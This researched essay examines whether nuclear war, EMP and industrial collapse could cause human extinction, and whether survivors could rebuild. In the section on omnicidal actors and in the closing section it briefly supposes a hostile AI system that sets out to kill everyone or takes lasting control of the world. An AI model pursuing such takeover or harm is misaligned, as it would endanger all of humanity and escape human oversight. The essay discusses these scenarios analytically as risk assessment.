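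In July 1962, a 1.4-megaton American test at that height put out about 300 street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the islands' electrical equipment kept working. Modern electronics are more delicate, and the slow pulse can be stronger over land, so Hawaii's experience is only mildly reassuring.

The claim that a long blackout could kill up to 90% of Americans goes back to a congressional hearing in July 2008. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described a novel in which only a tenth of the population survived. William Graham, who chaired a federal commission on electromagnetic pulse, replied that this was about right, since a basically rural economy could probably support only 30 million people. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, later repeated the figure when warning about what would happen within a year.

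This was a rough comparison with the past, not a calculation of deaths. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but it exported food and could have fed more. By 1910 it was feeding 92 million with few tractors and very little synthetic fertilizer. But American farms then had 24 million horses and mules, several times as many as the whole country has now, and a third of workers knew how to farm. A year without electricity would certainly kill a great many people, but nobody can say with confidence that it would kill 90%, which would still leave 34 million Americans alive.

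Later research has also cast doubt on whether one explosion could cause such a long blackout. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, calculated in 2017 that the slow pulse from one explosion would put 3 to 14 large American transformers at risk of overheating, depending on the explosion's location. In its final report in 2019, the institute concluded that an explosion could black out several states but not the whole country. The fast pulse could damage control equipment and slow repairs, unless utilities protected that equipment first.

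Former members of the commission objected that the institute had assumed too weak a pulse. The study also concentrated on the transmission network rather than power stations or customers' equipment. A large war might involve several explosions that produce a pulse and also destroy power stations on the ground, in which case the pulse would be one of many causes of the blackout. Sastry and colleagues expected the pulse to be devastating but left it out of their simulations because they couldn't reliably estimate its effects.

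### Losing industry everywhere at once

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much harvests would fall if electricity and industry failed worldwide. They used a statistical model that relates harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat to the use of fertilizer, pesticides and machinery. In the first year, while farmers still had stocks to ration, harvests would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, the losses would grow to between 35% and 48%. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75%, but most African countries would lose much less because their farmers already use fewer industrial products.

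These losses are smaller than those in the worst nuclear winter. About a third of the calories in the world's crops now go to animals, so half the normal harvest could feed nearly everyone if people ate those crops themselves and shared food evenly. But the loss estimates come from a model based on differences between working farms, most of which could still buy spare parts, so the real losses from losing industry might be larger.

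In a 2025 study, Florian Jehn and colleagues examined how a loss of infrastructure would affect the food trade. They found that most countries would lose a quarter to a half of their food imports, compared with half or more after a war that put 37 teragrams of soot into the atmosphere. They calculated only the effect of smaller harvests, but a real loss of industry would also stop many of the ships that carry food.

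Few people have tried to model what would happen to the rest of the world economy. *End time economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies only one study that attempted it for nuclear war, and that study dealt with food prices. Economists fit their models to ordinary years and mild recessions, so the models have little relevant data for a world that has lost half its factories.

### Chips and transformers

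The most advanced computer chips come from few places. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2024 that in 2022 Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity to make them and South Korea had the rest. New factories in the United States have since begun to spread production out, but all of them depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A war that hit a few industrial districts could stop the supply for years.

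That would be a disaster for the computer industry, especially AI companies, but it would not end industrial civilization. The world was thoroughly industrial in 1990, before such chips existed. Most factory machinery uses older kinds of chips that more countries can make, and chips already in use would last for years.

Power grids can't work without large transformers, and manufacturers build many of them to order. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported in 2024 that buyers were waiting 80 to 210 weeks for them, even with factories working normally. After a war, manufacturers would need electricity, special steel and copper to make replacements, and might have none of these. Engineers could take transformers from ruined districts, but moving machines that weigh hundreds of tonnes would be hard without heavy transport.

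### Could countries outside the war carry on alone?

If the cooling was mild, industry would probably continue at a much lower level in some countries outside the war. Hill complained in 1987 that most recovery studies considered only the American economy, although many countries might escape attack. The National Academies warned in 2025 that even a regional war could have significant effects worldwide, but still no one has shown in detail which industries in countries outside the war could survive without the trade they now rely on.

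Cuba and North Korea both remained industrial countries after losing cheap fuel and other supplies when the Soviet Union collapsed. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third and people went hungry, but farmers brought back oxen, city dwellers grew vegetables, and the country avoided mass famine. In North Korea, fertilizer and fuel ran short, floods followed, and a famine killed perhaps 600,000 to 1 million people, or 3% to 5% of the population. Both countries had outside help and could still buy some goods abroad, so life in a world without its main exporters would be harder than either example suggests.

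A country's size and natural resources would make a large difference. New Zealand has had no oil refinery since 2022. Brazil has oil, refineries and large hydroelectric dams, and in 2024 it made about 34 million tonnes of steel, more than the whole world made in 1900. Brazilian industry could shrink a great deal and still make tools, engines and simple electrical equipment. Its weakness is fertilizer, about 85% of which the country imports.

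China would matter most, because it accounts for nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing and might stay out of a war between Russia and NATO. If it did, its factories could supply much of what other countries had lost. But in the worst nuclear winter, those factories could stand idle even if undamaged, because their workers would be starving.

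## Could the survivors rebuild an industrial society?

Survivors of a worldwide collapse would probably rebuild an industrial society eventually, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that some people would survive. Recovery would be easier if some countries kept their factories. If industry stopped everywhere, people would have to start again with ruins, books and whatever fuel remained.

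### Herman Kahn's table

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, was the best-known optimist of the Cold War. His *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959) called all-out nuclear war a "limited catastrophe" and questioned whether it must threaten civilization. *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) matched numbers of American dead with the time the economy would take to recover. The middle column below is calculated from the 1960 population of about 180 million.

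| Americans killed | Share of population | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1% | 1 |
| 5 million | 3% | 2 |
| 10 million | 6% | 5 |
| 20 million | 11% | 10 |
| 40 million | 22% | 20 |
| 80 million | 44% | 50 |
| 160 million | 89% | 100 |

Every row works out to roughly half a year per million deaths, which suggests Kahn used a rule of thumb rather than calculating each case separately.

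Herman Kahn listed seven optimistic assumptions behind his view of recovery. They included that survivors would patch up the damage at once, keep the economy moving, clear the worst bottlenecks, go on working hard and accept more radiation than peacetime rules allow. His last assumption was that anything he had overlooked would prove unimportant. Nuclear winter, still unknown in 1960, could make that assumption badly wrong.

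Kahn's table also uses the number of deaths as a guide to the damage, which can be misleading. It lists a recovery time of ten years for 20 million deaths. Sastry and colleagues simulated an attack on the fuel supply that immediately killed about as many people, but the economy did not recover.

Official analysts were more cautious than Kahn. *The Effects of Nuclear War* expected the American economy to recover from an attack on missile silos and bases, though replacing the dead would take decades. It called the speed, and even the possibility, of recovery from a large attack on cities and industry "beyond calculation". A Cato Institute paper argued that the damage to society had been greatly understated.

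### Hiroshima, Germany and Japan

Hiroshima recovered quickly, but it had outside help. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez, a researcher, says that trains ran again on about the second day, a bank reopened within days, and homes that were still standing had power again in about a month. Soldiers from the port of Ujina, a few kilometres from the explosion, began rescue work on the day of the bombing, and the rest of Japan could still send doctors, food and engineers.

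West German industry passed its 1936 output by about 1950, and Japanese industry regained its mid-1930s level at about the same time. Both countries had lost less than photographs of their cities suggest. The war killed less than a tenth of Germans and about 4% of Japanese. Even after the bombing, West Germany had more industrial plant in 1948 than in 1936, because firms had built so much during the war.

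Both countries also had help. The United States gave West Germany about $1.4 billion through the Marshall Plan and Japan about $2 billion in aid, much of it as food and raw materials. American orders during the Korean War then kept Japanese factories busy. The money mattered less than having somebody to buy grain, oil and cotton from. After a worldwide collapse there might be no such supplier, so these recoveries are good evidence only about a war that leaves some industrial countries intact.

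### Would the survivors die out within a generation?

In 2020 Rodriguez published the most detailed analysis of whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She considered three cases.

| Killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to buildings, roads or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
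| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same or worse, plus biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

She defined each phrase numerically, and a commenter on her post quotes "very unlikely" as 1% to 10%. Rodriguez put the third case 10% to 20% above the second, which would make it between 11% and 30% if she meant percentage points. These are the chances of extinction once a catastrophe has killed that share of people, so they don't include the chance that a war would kill so many.

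Rodriguez's figure for the second case is at least a hundred times higher than Luke Oman's estimate for a severe nuclear winter. The commenter thought even 1% was too high, because 800 million people is about the world's population in 1750 and modern crops yield far more than crops did then. Rodriguez's range may partly reflect how little time she had. She spent one to ten hours on most of the questions and called the work a first step.

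Rodriguez's argument begins with stored food, which lasts longer when fewer people are eating it. She assumes that a nuclear war would destroy 55% of stocks. If the world now has about nine months' supply, the remaining 45% would feed today's population for four months, but 800 million people for more than three years. With 800,000 survivors, most of the food would spoil before they could eat it. She calls the time when stored food is still available the "grace period", and expects survivors to use it to learn to farm and fish.

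Many survivors would need to learn how to find and prepare food. Fit, well-equipped members of some European expeditions starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because they lacked this knowledge. But between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Rodriguez assumed that at least a tenth of those still alive after a collapse could keep themselves alive, which one commenter called far too low.

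She expected people to fight over food until the population fell to a number the supplies could support. After that, fighting would be more dangerous than sharing. Commenters replied that people also fight for revenge, or attack first because they fear being attacked. These motives could make the death toll much higher, but survivors without ships or aircraft would struggle to kill people on other continents.

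Rodriguez then calculated the chance that every group of survivors would die out. If each of *n* groups independently has a chance *p* of dying out, the chance that they all do is *p*ⁿ. The table shows the results for 800,000 survivors.

| How they live | Each group has a 99% chance of dying out | Each has a 90% chance | Each has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 1 in 3,100 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
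| 80 groups of 10,000 | 45% | 1 in 4,600 | Almost zero |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 92% | 43% | 17% |

A group of 100,000 would be much less likely to die out than a group of 1,000. Large groups look more dangerous in the table only because every row uses the same failure rates.

Rodriguez acknowledges that her weakest assumption is that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 5% chance that something kills every group, such as a longer winter than anyone expects, the chance of extinction is at least 5% no matter how many groups there are. Her calculation is therefore good evidence only that local droughts, epidemics and feuds wouldn't drive humanity extinct.

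She thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, or a death toll of 99.999% to 99.9999%.

### How few people are enough?

Rodriguez assumed that repopulating the Earth would take at least 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of both sexes. Very small populations become inbred, and more children inherit two copies of a harmful gene. Geneticists often use the rule of thumb that 50 breeding adults can avoid serious inbreeding for a few generations, but that about 500 are needed to keep enough genetic variety for the long term. Some geneticists now recommend doubling both numbers.

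Human populations have grown from very few founders. Fewer than thirty people settled Pitcairn Island in 1790, and by 1856 they had 193 descendants living there. The genes of modern Māori suggest that about 70 women were among the first settlers of New Zealand. Rodriguez mentions that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Ashkenazi Jews have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population still grew rapidly.

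Numbers like these are usually estimates of the effective population, which is the size of an idealized population with the same genetic variety. The actual number of people is often several times larger. The founders also arrived in places with food and a tolerable climate, whereas a few hundred people in a nuclear winter could all die in one bad season even if they had enough genetic variety.

Studies of interstellar travel have reached very different minimum populations. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that 98 people could populate a starship for more than 6,000 years under strict rules about who had children with whom. Cameron Smith recommended at least 14,000 in 2014, partly to allow for disasters on the way. The estimates differ because the first is closer to a genetic limit and the second to a safe number.

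Survivors could also be too scattered to find partners. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have about 1,900 square kilometres, and its nearest neighbours would be roughly 40 kilometres away. Bands of 100 would be about 140 kilometres apart. People could walk either distance unless an ocean or a mountain range lay in between, and Rodriguez expected survivors to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities.

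Regrowth could take anywhere from a century to several millennia, depending on how many people survive and how fast their numbers grow. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that a population reduced by 90% could recover in about 100 years at 2.2% a year, the fastest growth the world has seen, or in about 240 years at a rate she thought typical of farming societies. The slower rate is about 1% a year. Settlers with plenty of land have matched it, but the world's population grew at less than 0.1% a year for most of the time before industry. A population of 800,000 would take about 700 years to reach 800 million at 1% a year, and nearly 7,000 years at 0.1%.

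### Coal, oil and charcoal

The usual argument that collapse would be permanent is that we have already used the fuel a second industrial revolution would need. The first commercial American oil well, in 1859, struck oil 21 metres down. Oil companies now often drill several kilometres deep, sometimes under the sea, with equipment that only an industrial economy can make. Lewis Dartnell, the British scientist who wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding civilization, has argued that industrializing without coal might be possible but would be very difficult.

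William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks civilization would probably recover even if 99% of people died. But in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he treats the loss of easily mined coal as a serious threat to recovery, and gives this as another reason to stop burning it.

The argument is stronger for oil than for coal. People have mined roughly 400 billion tonnes of coal, and about a trillion tonnes remain in known reserves. Rodriguez says one mine, which she thinks is in Montana, has more coal near the surface than was used in the early Industrial Revolution, from about 1770 to 1830. This is plausible, because Britain mined about a billion tonnes in those years and Montana has tens of billions.

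She adds that people could dig this coal out with a shovel. That is too optimistic, because excavators in that region first strip off tens of metres of earth, though British miners in the eighteenth century worked at greater depths by hand. The coal is also far from the sea and poor for making steel. Australia, where many people might survive a nuclear winter, has about a seventh of the world's coal reserves, much of it in open-cut mines.

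So coal is not yet scarce enough to prevent recovery, but it could become that scarce. The world burns about 9 billion tonnes a year, roughly nine times what Britain mined in those first sixty years, and companies take the easiest coal first.

Charcoal could replace some of the coal. Brazil still makes iron with charcoal from plantation wood. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal used in England and Wales in 1850 with wood would have taken 48 million acres of woodland, more than the area of the two countries. A small surviving population would have far more forest per person. At Wrigley's rate, an acre of woodland supplies about as much heat each year as a ton of coal, so a twentieth of today's forests could supply roughly as much heat each year as all the coal the world burned in 1890. Moving that much wood without railways would be hard, so industry would probably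 grow up in small centres near forests and rivers.

### Scrap metal, books and skills

Metal would be easier to get than it was the first time. Buildings, vehicles and machines contain roughly 30 billion tonnes of steel, or nearly 400 tonnes for each survivor if 99% of people died. Copper ore mined today is often less than 1% copper, whereas the metal in old wiring is almost pure. Recycling aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make it from ore. Thin steel rusts away within decades, but thick beams and steel inside sound concrete last much longer. Blacksmiths could reshape scrap with charcoal fires, though melting steel in bulk takes hotter furnaces.

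Surviving books would also save time. Rodriguez thought there were about 120,000 libraries in the world. Books rot quickly in humid places but can last for centuries in dry ones, so she expected at least dozens of libraries to survive. People could learn even from a school textbook that germs cause disease and that a coil turning near a magnet produces electricity, facts that took scientists centuries to discover.

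Much practical knowledge is not in books. No single person knows how to run a power grid, and a manual for a chip factory is useless to someone who can't buy the chemicals. *The Effects of Nuclear War* suggested that a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable conditions, but noted that survivors would come disproportionately from the countryside and would lack some key industrial skills. Countries of that size have modern economies today, but they import most of their machinery.

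A useful technique can disappear even while examples of it remain. Builders took more than a thousand years to match Roman concrete, although Roman buildings were still standing. Rodriguez gives Japan as a counterexample, since it sent people abroad in the late nineteenth century to study foreign industry and bring back machines to take apart. That comparison is too favourable, because Japan could also buy new machines and hire foreign engineers to explain them, whereas survivors who found a rusted turbine would have nobody to explain it.

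### A damaged climate

A nuclear winter would be temporary, so it could kill most people without preventing their descendants from farming. Greenhouse warming lasts much longer. People developed farming only after the last ice age ended, about 11,700 years ago, and the climate became warmer and steadier. Some scientists think farming was impossible before then. A much hotter world would still have farmland, but survivors might have to abandon places where people now grow most of their food.

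Rebuilding with coal could make this worse. Rodriguez and Wiblin discuss a society that has enough coal to industrialize but too little accessible oil and gas, and too few people to manufacture solar panels and electronics. It would have to choose between burning more coal and ending its growth. Both consider this one of the more plausible ways for civilization to stagnate or collapse repeatedly. The society could get some of its power from old hydroelectric dams and simple wind turbines instead, since engineers were building both before 1900.

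### Was the Industrial Revolution a lucky accident?

Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, which suggests that it would begin again if people lost it. Industrialization began only once, in Britain in the eighteenth century. Some historians think it depended on an unusual combination of high wages and cheap coal. The first successful steam engines burned so much coal that they paid for themselves mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. China was producing iron on a large scale in the eleventh century but did not industrialize.

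The fact that industrialization began independently only once is weak evidence that it was unlikely. British methods spread so quickly that no other country had time to industrialize independently, so we can't tell how many would have. Survivors would also know that engines and electric motors work, and could skip the least efficient designs. If one society adopted these machines, its neighbours would have reason to copy it, since they might otherwise be conquered. Stagnation would be permanent only if every society rejected progress for a very long time.

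Rodriguez guessed that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that even a hundred survivors living as hunter-gatherers would recover within 20,000 years. During a long delay, humanity would face supervolcanoes and asteroids without modern technology, but such disasters are rare. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the age of our species to estimate that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000. At that upper limit, the risk would be about 2% over 2,000 years and 11% over 10,000.

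Historians have studied many collapses, but they were all regional. When Roman rule ended in western Europe, the eastern empire lasted almost another thousand years. Haydn Belfield connects this history with the study of extinction in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp argues that ordinary people were often better off after an ancient state fell, because they could go back to farming without paying taxes. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because most people now can't feed themselves without global systems.

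The evidence about short-term survival is much better than the evidence about recovery. People lived without industry for nearly all of our species' roughly 300,000 years, including in deserts, in the Arctic and on small islands. But the world has never had to regain industry after losing it, so any estimate of how long recovery would take, or of the chance that it would never happen, is a guess based on a single industrial revolution.

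## What could someone who wanted to kill everyone achieve with nuclear weapons?

An omnicidal actor (a person, group, state or AI system that intends to kill everyone) that controlled all of today's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably destroy industrial civilization but leave survivors. Such an actor could do much more harm than two countries at war, but would have the same number of warheads. This conclusion is much less certain for the arsenals that rich countries could build if they tried.

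### What intent changes

Nearly all the survival estimates are for wars that governments fight for political ends. A government at war usually wants something left afterwards, including its own people. It keeps weapons in reserve, may stop if the enemy gives in, and has little reason to bomb countries that stayed out. Australia, New Zealand and much of Africa and South America look like refuges in these estimates partly because nobody attacks them.

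Someone who wanted to kill everyone would have no reason for this restraint, so neutral countries would lose much of their protection. Attacking cities everywhere might also produce more soot than the 150-teragram case, which assumes only about a third as many warheads as the world has. Tripling the warheads probably wouldn't triple the soot, because the extra ones would hit less dense cities or cities that had already burned. But Luke Oman's very low estimate of the odds of extinction doesn't apply to such an attack, because he based it on people surviving in the southern hemisphere.

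An attacker who wanted to kill everyone would face the same physical limits as any other. At realistic yields, lethal fallout from all the world's warheads would cover no more than about a tenth of the Earth's land, wherever the attacker aimed, and shelters would work just as well. Well over a billion people live outside towns and cities.

Suppose a malicious attacker raised the death toll from 80% to 99%. The number of survivors would fall from 1.6 billion to 82 million, which is still about 16,000 times the forecasting tournament's extinction threshold. The attacker would then have to find these people, which would take fuel, aircraft, communications and loyal helpers for years. The attack would have destroyed most of those things, and the attacker would be living in the same ruins as everyone else, unless it was an AI system that could manage without human industry. The most likely result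 is therefore collapse rather than extinction.

Nobody seems to have published a probability of extinction for an attack designed to cause it. Ladish put the chance of extinction from a war between states below 1%, and the chance from a deliberate attempt must be higher. A guess of a few per cent is defensible, but so is a much lower one. We can be more confident that collapse is far more likely than extinction, because humanity needs only a few thousand people to survive somewhere. The main uncertainty is the climate, because an unusually long nuclear winter would affect all the survivors at once.

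### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn supposed in *On Thermonuclear War* that for $10 billion the United States could build a device, buried thousands of feet underground, that could destroy all human life (Air Force Magazine printed an extract in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*). A computer connected to hundreds of sensors would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. The price is within the range that James Arnold had estimated for a cobalt bomb ten years earlier. But Kahn called the machine entirely hypothetical and assumed it would work, so his thought experiment is not evidence that anyone could build one.

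Kahn used the doomsday machine to test an idea about deterrence. According to the Hudson Institute, a research organisation he helped to found, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The machine would be about as frightening, inexorable and persuasive as a weapon could be. It would also be fairly cheap, at about a fifth of what the United States spent on its forces in 1960. But coding errors could set it off, and it would be completely uncontrollable.

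Kahn rejected the machine mainly because, if deterrence failed, it would automatically kill too many people, with no chance for anyone to intervene. Putting people in control of it didn't satisfy him either, because he thought no Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals that kind of power over the whole world. He expected most leaders to prefer a large risk of surprise attack, or concessions close to surrender.

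Kahn also considered a more ambitious version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, whose computer would monitor world affairs and blow up the world if the Soviet Union broke any rule on a published list. The Soviets would then rush to build their own. He wrote that the two lists would almost certainly conflict, because the first rule on each would probably forbid the other side to have a doomsday machine.

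Kahn had worried that if he discussed the idea, some colonel would draw up an official requirement for one, but everyone he spoke to found it unacceptable. Besides the moral objections, he thought both superpowers had too much to lose. This helps to explain why states haven't built such a machine, but it is no reassurance about someone who wants to die along with everyone else. Such a person wouldn't mind that the weapon would kill their own side, and wouldn't need it as a deterrent. They would still need money, engineers and years of work without being stopped.

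### The Soviet Perimeter system

The closest real system to Kahn's machine is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which Soviet engineers devised in the 1970s. As the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair described it in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), the Soviet general staff could activate the system in advance during a crisis. If it then lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to missiles across the Soviet Union. American intelligence tracked a test in November 1984. Blair called it a doomsday machine and wrote that a small team had to be present but the rest was automatic. He added that American commanders had long had authority to retaliate in similar circumstances.

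Others describe a less automatic system. The National Interest's *Dead Hand* reports widespread disagreement about how much it could do without people and whether it exists today. Two Russian specialists, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, told Wired in 2009 that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders and was never a traditional doomsday machine (reproduced in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*). Leaders would feel less pressure to launch early on a doubtful warning if they knew Moscow could always hit back.

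Perimeter is closer to another of Kahn's imaginary devices, the Homicide Pact Machine, which would ensure that if one side attacked, each side would destroy the other. Kahn noticed that policymakers disliked this device less, because they preferred being killed by the enemy to being killed by their own equipment. Perimeter would fire the ordinary arsenal at the enemy, without adding warheads or causing attacks on neutral countries. It could therefore affect the chance of a nuclear war, especially an accidental one, but it hardly affects the chance that a war would leave no survivors.

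### Who would want everyone dead?

Bostrom calls people who would act to destroy civilization, even if doing so badly harmed them, the "apocalyptic residual". He and Matthew van der Merwe argued in a 2021 essay, which Mind Matters (2021) quotes, that people are so varied that some will always make this choice, out of hatred, nihilism, revenge or delusion, or as part of an extortion plot. Ćirković replies in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the group's size depends partly on politics, because totalitarian rule and ideology radicalize many of its members. His main illustration is a character in a novel, which is weak evidence. Someone can want to end civilization without wanting to end humanity, so omnicidal actors are only part of the residual.

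The philosopher Émile Torres has written most about who might want to kill everyone. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres points out that a person who intends human extinction must want everyone else dead and accept their own death. This rules out nearly all states and political terrorists. For example, Torres notes in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) that the Irish Republican Army couldn't have won Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity.

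In 2018 Torres published a fuller typology, based on asking who would press a button that instantly killed everyone. It includes four human types, as well as superintelligent machines and hostile extraterrestrials. The last column below is an assessment of how well nuclear weapons would serve each type and is not part of the typology.

| Type | Reason for wanting it | Example of the outlook | Would nuclear weapons serve the aim? |
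|---|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic terrorists | The world must end before a better one can begin | Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | Perhaps, if the aim is a final war |
| Radical environmentalists | Nature would be better off without people | The Gaia Liberation Front | Badly, because they would harm other species too |
| People with extreme moral theories | Without people there is no human suffering | A "world-exploder" that the philosopher R. N. Smart described in 1958 | Badly, because survivors would suffer terribly |
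| Lone attackers | Hatred or revenge, extended to everyone | Eric Harris, one of the Columbine school killers | Yes, but they have no way to get them |

For someone who wants to end all suffering, a nuclear attack that failed to kill everyone would be worse than no attack. Nuclear weapons would better suit someone who wanted industrial society to collapse without human extinction. Torres gives the example of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who wanted to destroy it but not humanity.

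Torres's *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023) separates four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Many dangerous people ultimately want only one of these. The distinction matters for Aum Shinrikyo, which writers often cite as a group that wanted to kill everyone.

Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring on the apocalypse. It had many members with scientific training, and it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and even a machine to cause earthquakes. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Aum never obtained a nuclear weapon and had nothing like the means to kill everyone. It probably didn't want to, since it taught that its own followers would survive the final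 war. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack and concluded that they hoped to be among those who rebuilt the world. Torres found no notable group that had wanted both to kill everyone else and to die.

### Why only states have had the means

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity, but they argue that one person would have great difficulty doing it alone. A group would need members who all shared the aim, and few ideologies lead to it. They also judge that terrorists who got nuclear weapons couldn't get enough to threaten humanity. A group might instead try to provoke a war between states, but that depends on how leaders react, and it would then be up to those leaders to limit or stop the war. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude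 that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause extinction or a global collapse, at least in the near to medium term.

Nuclear weapons have stayed with states because the material for them is difficult and expensive to make. Nine countries have them, and Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed to have ever had one. Having few owners reduces the risk even if nobody is malicious. Torres imagines 500 people with access to a doomsday button, each with a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance that at least one of them presses it in a decade is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. With nine people it would be about 9%.

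A head of state who came to want everyone dead would be the most dangerous case, because they would already have an arsenal. The president of the United States can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Hitler is a partial precedent for such a leader. In March 1945, with the war lost, he ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry, transport and bridges. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked to obstruct the order, and officials and officers left much of it undone.

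That example is only mildly reassuring, because wrecking a country by hand takes weeks and many willing people, whereas missile crews train to carry out a valid order within minutes. But existing war plans presumably concentrate on likely enemies, so an attack on the whole world would need new plans, and the officers who drew them up would be targeting their own families. The leader would also control only one country's weapons. Russia has the most, with about 44% of the world total.

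### Could larger arsenals kill everyone?

Carl Shulman, who had interviewed Oman, made the best case against relying on today's warhead numbers. In *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* (2020), he agreed with Ladish that current arsenals would be very unlikely to cause extinction directly. But he argued that the world once had more than 70,000 warheads and could now afford far more.

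The United States was spending over $700 billion a year on its military, about a thirtieth of its economy, compared with about a tenth at the height of the Cold War. If it returned to a tenth and spent half of that on nuclear weapons, they would receive about $1.05 trillion a year. Shulman estimated the marginal cost of a weapon at about $20 million and the full cost of an intercontinental missile at $50 million to $100 million. He concluded that the United States and China could each build more than 20,000 missiles, with several warheads apiece, and that the total could reach millions of warheads in a decade or so.

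His figure of 20,000 missiles is about what the United States could buy in one year at the lowest price. The table extends the calculation to ten years of American spending, with five warheads on each missile. Its last row uses a Brookings Institution estimate that the American nuclear programme, which built about 70,000 warheads, cost about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars.

| Assumed cost | American warheads after ten years |
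|---|---|
| $50 million per missile, including its warheads | 1,050,000 |
| $100 million per missile, including its warheads | 525,000 |
| $100 million per missile, plus $20 million per warhead | 260,000 |
| Cold War average, about $130 million per warhead in 2020 dollars | 80,000 |

China's economy was about 70% as large as America's in 2020, so an equal effort there would raise each total by about 70%. Even at the lowest price, the two countries together would reach only about 1.8 million. Recent prices are also far above Shulman's. In July 2024 the Pentagon estimated that its new Sentinel missiles would cost about $141 billion, or more than $200 million each, including silos but not warheads. Mass production would lower the price, as Shulman expected, though nobody knows how far.

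The American stockpile grew by more than 6,000 warheads in 1960 alone, when the economy was less than a fifth of its 2020 size. The same share of the 2020 economy would add about 350,000 in a decade. Plutonium would be a bottleneck, because a million warheads would need several thousand tonnes and the world's separated stock is under 600. So Shulman's "millions" is too high for a decade, but hundreds of thousands is plausible if both countries made it their main national project. He added that if AI and robotics greatly sped up economic growth, the numbers could be orders of magnitude higher.

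There is no sign of a build-up on that scale. Building a million warheads in ten years would mean making about 100,000 a year, but usable stockpiles are growing by little more than a hundred a year.

But an arsenal that size would weaken much of the argument that humanity would survive. Lethal fallout from a million 100-kiloton warheads would cover about two-thirds of the world's land, at 1,000 square kilometres per megaton, compared with less than 1% for today's warheads at the same yield. The real area would be smaller because many plumes would overlap or fall in the sea. People in good shelters could still survive, but with warheads no longer scarce, survival would depend on those shelters and on luck. Extinction might not even require anyone who wanted to kill everyone, since fallout from a war between two states could poison countries that neither had attacked.

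Shulman also argued that governments could greatly increase the radiation by changing what the weapons were made of. A million 100-kiloton warheads would have about ten times the energy that Szilard's worldwide cobalt bomb would need. Ladish replied that such weapons would have somewhat less explosive yield, and that adopting them would be a large change of strategy after seventy years without them. He put the chance of that change in the next seventy years at about 3%.

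Shulman also argued that an all-out war might involve several kinds of weapon, including biological ones, whose combined effects could cause extinction even if none would alone. If two causes of death each independently left 1% of people alive, only 820,000 of 8.2 billion would survive both. A third would leave 8,200. The causes wouldn't really be independent, because people on a remote island might escape all of them for the same reason. Some would also weaken others, as a war that ended air travel would slow an epidemic. But survival estimates for nuclear war alone don't rule out extinction in a war of this kind, and no one has a good estimate of its likelihood.

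When another commenter asked for a probability, Shulman put the chance that nuclear weapons alone would directly cause extinction by 2100 at well below 0.1%. He thought they were more likely to contribute to extinction in a war that also involved biological weapons and AI. Ladish accepted that larger or different arsenals could make extinction more likely and edited his post to say it dealt with present risks.

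## Is it an argument against AI extinction that killing everyone is hard?

The difficulty of killing everyone is good evidence against a hostile AI system wiping out humanity in a single attack with existing weapons, but weak evidence about what would happen after AI systems took lasting control of the world. A system with that much power could kill everyone over centuries, or could make the Earth uninhabitable without meaning to.

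People who doubt that AI could cause extinction often reason like this:

1. No weapon that anyone now has could reach every human being.
2. An AI system that set out to kill everyone would have to use existing weapons or invent better ones.
3. It probably couldn't invent anything good enough.
4. So AI is unlikely to cause human extinction.

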